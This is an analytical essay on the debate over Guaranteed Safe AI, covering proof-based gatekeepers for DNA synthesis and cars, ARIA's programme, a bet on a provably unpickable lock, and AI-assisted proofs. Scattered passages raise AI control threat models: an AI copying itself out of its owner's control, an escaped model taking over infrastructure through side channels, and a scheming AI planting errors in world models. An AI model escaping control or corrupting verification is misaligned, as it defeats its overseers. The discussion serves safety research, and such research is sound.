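Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA to order. In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems would not produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", and that synthesis machines would not run without "a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove its product harmless to people, and said that doing so would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". His reading slightly merges the two clauses but is a natural one.

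Part of the difficulty is writing the specification. A programmer who likes verified code gave a software example in a comment on Dickson's post. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but far harder to prove that it will never, through some series of innocent-looking requests, trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every way in which everything else could go wrong. Specifying "safe for humans" poses the same problem, and people understand the human body much less well than a database.

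Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" automatic judgements of safety. They assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and that the machine would make only those. Ammann proposes to screen each order for one condition that a particular kind of harm requires, and to refuse any order that might meet it. She accepts that this would also block some beneficial products, and that the full system she has in mind is beyond current technology.

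| Objection | 2023 wording: proof of safety for humans | Omohundro's approved list | Ammann's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can model the effects well enough | Applies in full | Applies to the board, not the machine | Applies to the one condition screened |
| The specification misses some harms | Applies in full | Applies if the board approves something harmful | Applies to every other kind of harm |
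| It blocks legitimate research | Applies to anything nobody can prove safe | Applies until the board approves new work | Applies to harmless orders that fail the screen |
| The proof may not match the machine | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Omohundro's version is the easiest to defend because it requires the least to be proved mathematically. Checking an order against a list is easy to specify, and the remaining technical task is to stop anyone from bypassing the check. But the proof then shows only that the machine obeys the board. The board's members still have to use their judgement to answer the question raised by Hatfield-Dodds's exercise about the biology lab. The list is a sensible safeguard, but proving that a machine follows it is a much smaller claim than the one made in 2023.

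Even simple security properties can take a long time to specify. A commenter with a background in cryptography told Goldhaber and Omohundro that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the ones the pair want to formalise, and asked where their optimism came from.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees

Omohundro also argued under Dickson's post that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, if a system has some safety property, a formal proof of it must exist. If that were right, the absence of any possible proof would show that a system was unsafe.

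The theorem is about axioms, the statements from which a proof starts. Logicians call anything that satisfies a set of axioms a model of them, which is a different sense of the word from "world model". Gödel showed that a statement in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, can be proved from the axioms if it is true in *every* model of them. Omohundro himself states the theorem this way elsewhere in the thread. But a physical system is at best one of many models.

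Suppose the pressure in the real tank never rises by more than 0.4 bar a minute. With the original program, which opens the valve at 8 bar, a tank that starts below 8 bar never passes 8.5. That is a true safety property of this tank. But the axioms allow a rise of 1 bar a minute, and at that rate the pressure could reach 8.9 bar. The property is false in a model that the axioms allow, so it can't be proved from them. An engineer could make it provable by adding the 0.4-bar limit as an axiom, but only measurement can show that the new axiom is true. In a trivial sense every true property has a proof, because the property itself can be added as an axiom.

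The claim fails for pure software too, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A controller could work through every possible proof from the usual axioms of mathematics and open a floodgate if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the floodgate never opens, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

Omohundro's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He wants engineers to design systems they can prove safe, and to keep unproven ones away from the public. He argues that a good programmer already has an informal argument for why the code is correct, and that a formal version is typically only four to ten times as long. That is a reasonable case for verified software, but for physical systems the informal argument has to include facts about the world, and turning those facts into axioms doesn't make them more certain.

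### A car that is safe if the assumptions hold

David Manheim tried to show that proof can still be useful in the physical world. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, he proposes to build a car in layers. The bottom layer is a verified operating-system kernel. Engineers measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network drives, but a simple verified program blocks any action that breaks a set of formal rules. Manheim takes these rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye. The rules define what a car must do to avoid *causing* an accident.

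One rule concerns the distance to the car in front. In a simplified version, both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second. The car in front might brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop within 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. The car behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 5, so it needs 30 + 30²/(2 × 5), or 120 metres. Given these assumptions, it is a theorem that a gap of 64 metres is enough. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4, it needs about 143 metres to stop, so it hits the car in front.

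Manheim first wrote that if everyone followed the rules, the cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic called this an obvious falsehood, because the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road's layout, and pedestrians don't follow the formal rules. Manheim replied that the Mobileye paper does deal with pedestrians. He also said he had meant accidents the car *causes*, and corrected the sentence. But causes are hard to define too. Another commenter asked who is to blame when a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city failed to salt. A third suspected that the verified program would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

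Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, said that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can fully measure its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "setting aside", and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed his title. For his car, the assumptions still include the tyres' grip, the software's interpretation of the road and the behaviour of other road users.

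## What the narrower plans would achieve, and the bet on an unpickable lock

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates shift scope, using closed domains to argue that GSAI is feasible and near-future AI to argue that it matters. He added that they present GSAI as an extension of current safety practice while calling that practice "irresponsible and inadequate". At least once, the same person made both claims about scope. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. He wanted early applications in areas that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", and suggested electricity grids and supply chains. He also wanted the programme to lead to a defence against "rogue AIs" strong enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

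In Dalrymple's plan, a success in a narrow domain would persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees is practical. The main players in AI could then agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until the world had defences against rogue AIs. He thinks this agreement would be rational if the work took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, but he doesn't show that GSAI would meet the 5% condition. So the narrow applications were mainly a way to win a political argument, and the safety benefit depended on winning it.

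Ammann instead wants GSAI for AI systems that could greatly help a criminal, or copy themselves out of their owner's control, but could not discover new physics just by computing. GSAI would contain such a system and still get useful work out of it. Each application might be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them. She also expects verified software, power grids and water supplies to make large-scale attacks harder.

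Containment works only if the AI's owner uses it. Stronger infrastructure also protects against AIs whose owners don't contain them, so it is more useful if some companies ignore the plan.

Some proponents have adopted the modest version. Dougherty (2024) started a newsletter on GSAI with *July 2024 Welcome Edition*. In October 2025 he published *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, which treats formal verification as one layer of defence among several and complains that earlier position papers "caused problems by taking the opposite stance". He isn't trying to prove that an AI is correct, and he considers it hopeless to apply formal methods to the neural network itself. But he reports an email from Omohundro, who would rather close the gap between specifications and the world than fully embrace layered defence. Hatfield-Dodds's objections apply mainly to Omohundro's position, since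 he has little to dispute with Dougherty. A GSAI researcher who favours the layered view conceded in a comment on Ammann's post that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if people agree with that view.

### Is better software security AI safety?

One commenter told Hatfield-Dodds that most of the GSAI proposals were vaporware or in their infancy, but that the part about securing software was worth saving. Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be great, and that AI might change the economics of software enough to make it happen, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". He then clarified that software security can be part of such an agenda.

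Another commenter argued that safety and security are inseparable. Suppose a company builds a powerful AI that does what its owners want, and they plan to use it to slow a dangerous race towards superintelligence. If another state steals a copy and uses it to speed the race up, the plan fails even though the AI was safe. The commenter thought the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state. Security also matters for AI control, the study of how to get useful work from an AI that might be hostile. The newsletter's author recalls that a control researcher told him "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked him to make sure that SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, wasn't broken.

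That is a good argument for including security in a safety plan, and Hatfield-Dodds already grants it in his clarification. His original point is that secure software doesn't make an AI behave well. A company's own model can give dangerous advice to an authorized customer while every server involved works as specified. A proof about SSH also doesn't stop an employee with a valid login from copying the model.

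A power company protects its grid only as far as the expected losses justify the cost. The newsletter's author argues that the prospect of superintelligence could justify much more protection, because a hardened grid might make it harder for a model that had escaped its owners to take over. He doesn't claim that hardening would stop an arbitrarily capable AI, which could probably still escape through side channels (physical effects, such as timing, that the specification leaves out).

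### The bet

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In August 2024 Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt this, or that an attempt would fail at design or manufacture, or produce a lock that could be picked. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". The project is small enough for one team, but it requires a model of physical objects and a specification that holds against intelligent opponents.

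Hatfield-Dodds offered to risk up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1. One commenter, apparently Ben Goldhaber, accepted and staked $1,000 against his $10,000. The commenter wrote as a co-author of the 2024 GSAI paper.

If the lock succeeds with probability *p*, the taker expects to gain 10,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which equals 11,000*p* − 1,000. This is zero when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. At a 20% chance of success, the taker expects to gain $1,200, and at 5%, the taker expects to lose $450. Accepting the bet therefore required only believing that the project had a slightly better than one-in-eleven chance of success.

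The two of them agreed on these terms under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post:

| Deadline | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Nobody has a formally verified design, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Someone picks the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts make credible attempts, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and fail | The taker wins |
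| Either | It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one | Neutral: each gives half their stake to charity |

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are safe from picking, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that the workings of ordinary locks are widely known, so a secret design would show only that secrets are harder to exploit. The taker questioned the demand for three copies, since even one working prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock that can be made only once isn't usable in practice, and that someone might bend a part a few hours into the challenge. The taker agreed. The arbiter, Raemon of the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong, said he would probably defer to a majority vote of the team because he doesn't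 know the field well.

In the neutral result, Hatfield-Dodds would give away $5,000 and the taker $500. If the probability of this result were above one in six, he would expect to lose money even if he were certain that no lock would succeed.

### What counts as picking a lock?

One commenter asked whether it would count as picking if a custom device opened the lock without damage, using a mechanical trick that would surprise a locksmith. The commenter assumed it would, unless the device was a robot arm that took the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape. A third said that any definition would have unanticipated holes and that finding a good definition was a large part of the project, and wanted the arbiter to judge the definition after somebody had produced a proof.

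Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. He also described how he would design the lock. In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether the shape is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Suppose a lock has five pins, each of which the key must lift to one of ten heights. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible keys. But if a picker can feel when a single pin reaches the right height, finding the combination takes at most 5 × 10, or 50, tries. Omohundro would use separate parts for sensing and checking, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct key from the part they can touch.

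Even with a perfect separation, an attacker can try every key. If the lock has only the thousand possible keys that the bet requires, trying them all at ten seconds each takes less than three hours. If trying every key counts as picking, no lock with so few keys is unpickable, and a designer needs many more keys or a mechanism that limits the number of tries. If it doesn't count, a valid proof could cover a lock that a burglar can open in an afternoon. The theorem's scope therefore depends on how picking is defined, and that definition can't be derived from mathematics.

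The physical model raises a similar problem. Omohundro himself warned that an attacker may work at a deeper level of physics than an engineer's model describes. For example, the attacker might alter how a factory makes a steel beam. A proof that treats the lock's parts as rigid does not cover what happens when they bend. The bet tests the model by requiring several real copies of the lock and giving them to experts.

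### What a win would show

Sometime between September 2025 and July 2026, the taker told Hatfield-Dodds that their probability of success had fallen below 10%. They had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months, and none had. They didn't concede, because they were unsure how much AI could do by itself. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless there is a verified design and three copies by the first deadline, 31 December 2026. The thread records no design.

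If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to make the lock, that will be only weak evidence that it is impossible. It will be better evidence about the advocates' priorities, since they chose the project, described it as concrete and then didn't attempt it. He had offered to discuss a bet that would apply only if someone registered an attempt, which would have tested feasibility more directly, but the final terms don't include that condition.

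Hatfield-Dodds made a second offer to bet, this time against a formally specified library of all the popular machine-learning methods with useful bounds on their behaviour, because of the trouble with rounding and variable hardware. He was also willing to bet against other projects on the list that had a physical component, if both sides could agree on a test. Omohundro declined, writing that he wasn't "into betting" and that he was saying the projects should happen, not that they would. This is a fair distinction, since a project can be worth doing even if nobody funds it. But Omohundro also said that he saw no "huge barriers", and a bet that applied only if someone attempted the project would have tested that claim without requiring him to predict whether anyone would fund it.

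### Is it still vaporware?

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called GSAI "vaporware", a product announced but not delivered. He said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet, but that detailed papers and posts didn't persuade him. A commenter thought this unfair because the GSAI paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the approach, and no GSAI researcher the commenter knew of had promised a significant project for 2024. The commenter said several of these researchers wanted to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to make the engineering cheaper.

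ARIA's programme has since changed considerably. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, published a second version of the thesis in May 2026 as the programme's director.

| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to wider safety | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Infrastructure and institutions that withstand attacks and accidents better |
| Machine learning | A major project to fine-tune frontier models | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to tools for AI agents |
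| First applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity, then physical systems |
| Promised result | A convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain | Demonstrations on important systems, and an open-source toolkit |

Ammann attributes the change to AI improving faster than the programme had expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The second reason removes the main link in Dalrymple's argument between narrow applications and protection from rogue AIs. What remains is close to the security work that Hatfield-Dodds had welcomed while doubting that it was a safety agenda.

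The 2026 thesis reports no finished demonstration from the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work. HACMS was an American military research programme that ended years before anyone proposed GSAI. Its verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is impressive, but it is conventional software verification, without an advanced AI proposing the helicopter's actions or a gatekeeper checking them against a model of the world.

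The charge of vaporware was premature in early 2025, and it never applied to verified software, which HACMS had already tried on real systems. The charge still applies to the more ambitious plan for physical systems, at least going by ARIA's own account.

### AI-written proofs and AI-written tests

Dickson's fourth limitation was that major help from AI would come too late. He accepted that AI would probably help to find proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with the earlier steps, modelling and specification.

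Progress on proofs has been fast. Ammann noted in early 2025 that the share of problems AI systems could solve in miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics exercises, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) says formal methods are within practical reach in a way they weren't five years earlier, and mentions that Amazon's cloud business verifies its authorization language, Cedar, in the proof language Lean.

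Without such help, software proofs have taken a great deal of work. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, and Ammann writes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. She thinks AI tools can change that.

The amount of work also depends on what is being proved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires. It is much easier to specify that a program never makes a memory error, such as reading data outside the space set aside for it, because this means much the same for every program and nobody has to write down what a particular program is for. Such a proof is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't show that the program does its job, so a sorting function that always returns the empty list could pass.

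Progress on miniF2F suggests that AI can help a good deal with proofs before it is superintelligent, although those exercises are mathematics, not software. It doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about modelling and specification. It also has little bearing on Hatfield-Dodds's argument about world models, because mathematical statements and code are already exact objects that a proof can refer to, unlike an electricity grid or a biology lab.

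In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds co-authored a study of AI agents that do property-based testing, the method he prefers. The agent reads a program and its documentation, works out what should always be true of the program, and writes and runs the tests. When a test fails, anyone can rerun the input, but someone still has to decide whether the program is wrong or the agent misunderstood its purpose. The study is relevant to his claim that developers should extend current techniques. The agent also does part of the step that Dickson thought hardest, because it proposes the properties itself.

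Ammann argues for preferring proofs here because an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas verified software might end the contest between them. She is right about any kind of bug that a proof rules out completely, but a proof of memory safety won't reveal that a payment program charges customers twice. For the bugs that a proof doesn't rule out, defenders have the advantage of testing a program before they release it.

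AI may eventually help with world models too. Ammann wants AI assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while human experts check the result. She doesn't want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then put an error into the world model, where no proof checker would catch it.

So the human part of the work matters more when proofs are easy to produce. *Asking the Right Question* describes the ideal as a person checking the "short, human-readable end of an argument" while a machine checks the long end. The human end is very short for memory safety, but for a power grid it includes the whole model of the grid, and Ammann's programme is still developing a language for writing such models. She also lists how much AI can help as one of the programme's open questions, and says the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI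 systems are. She is watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it is safe to assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
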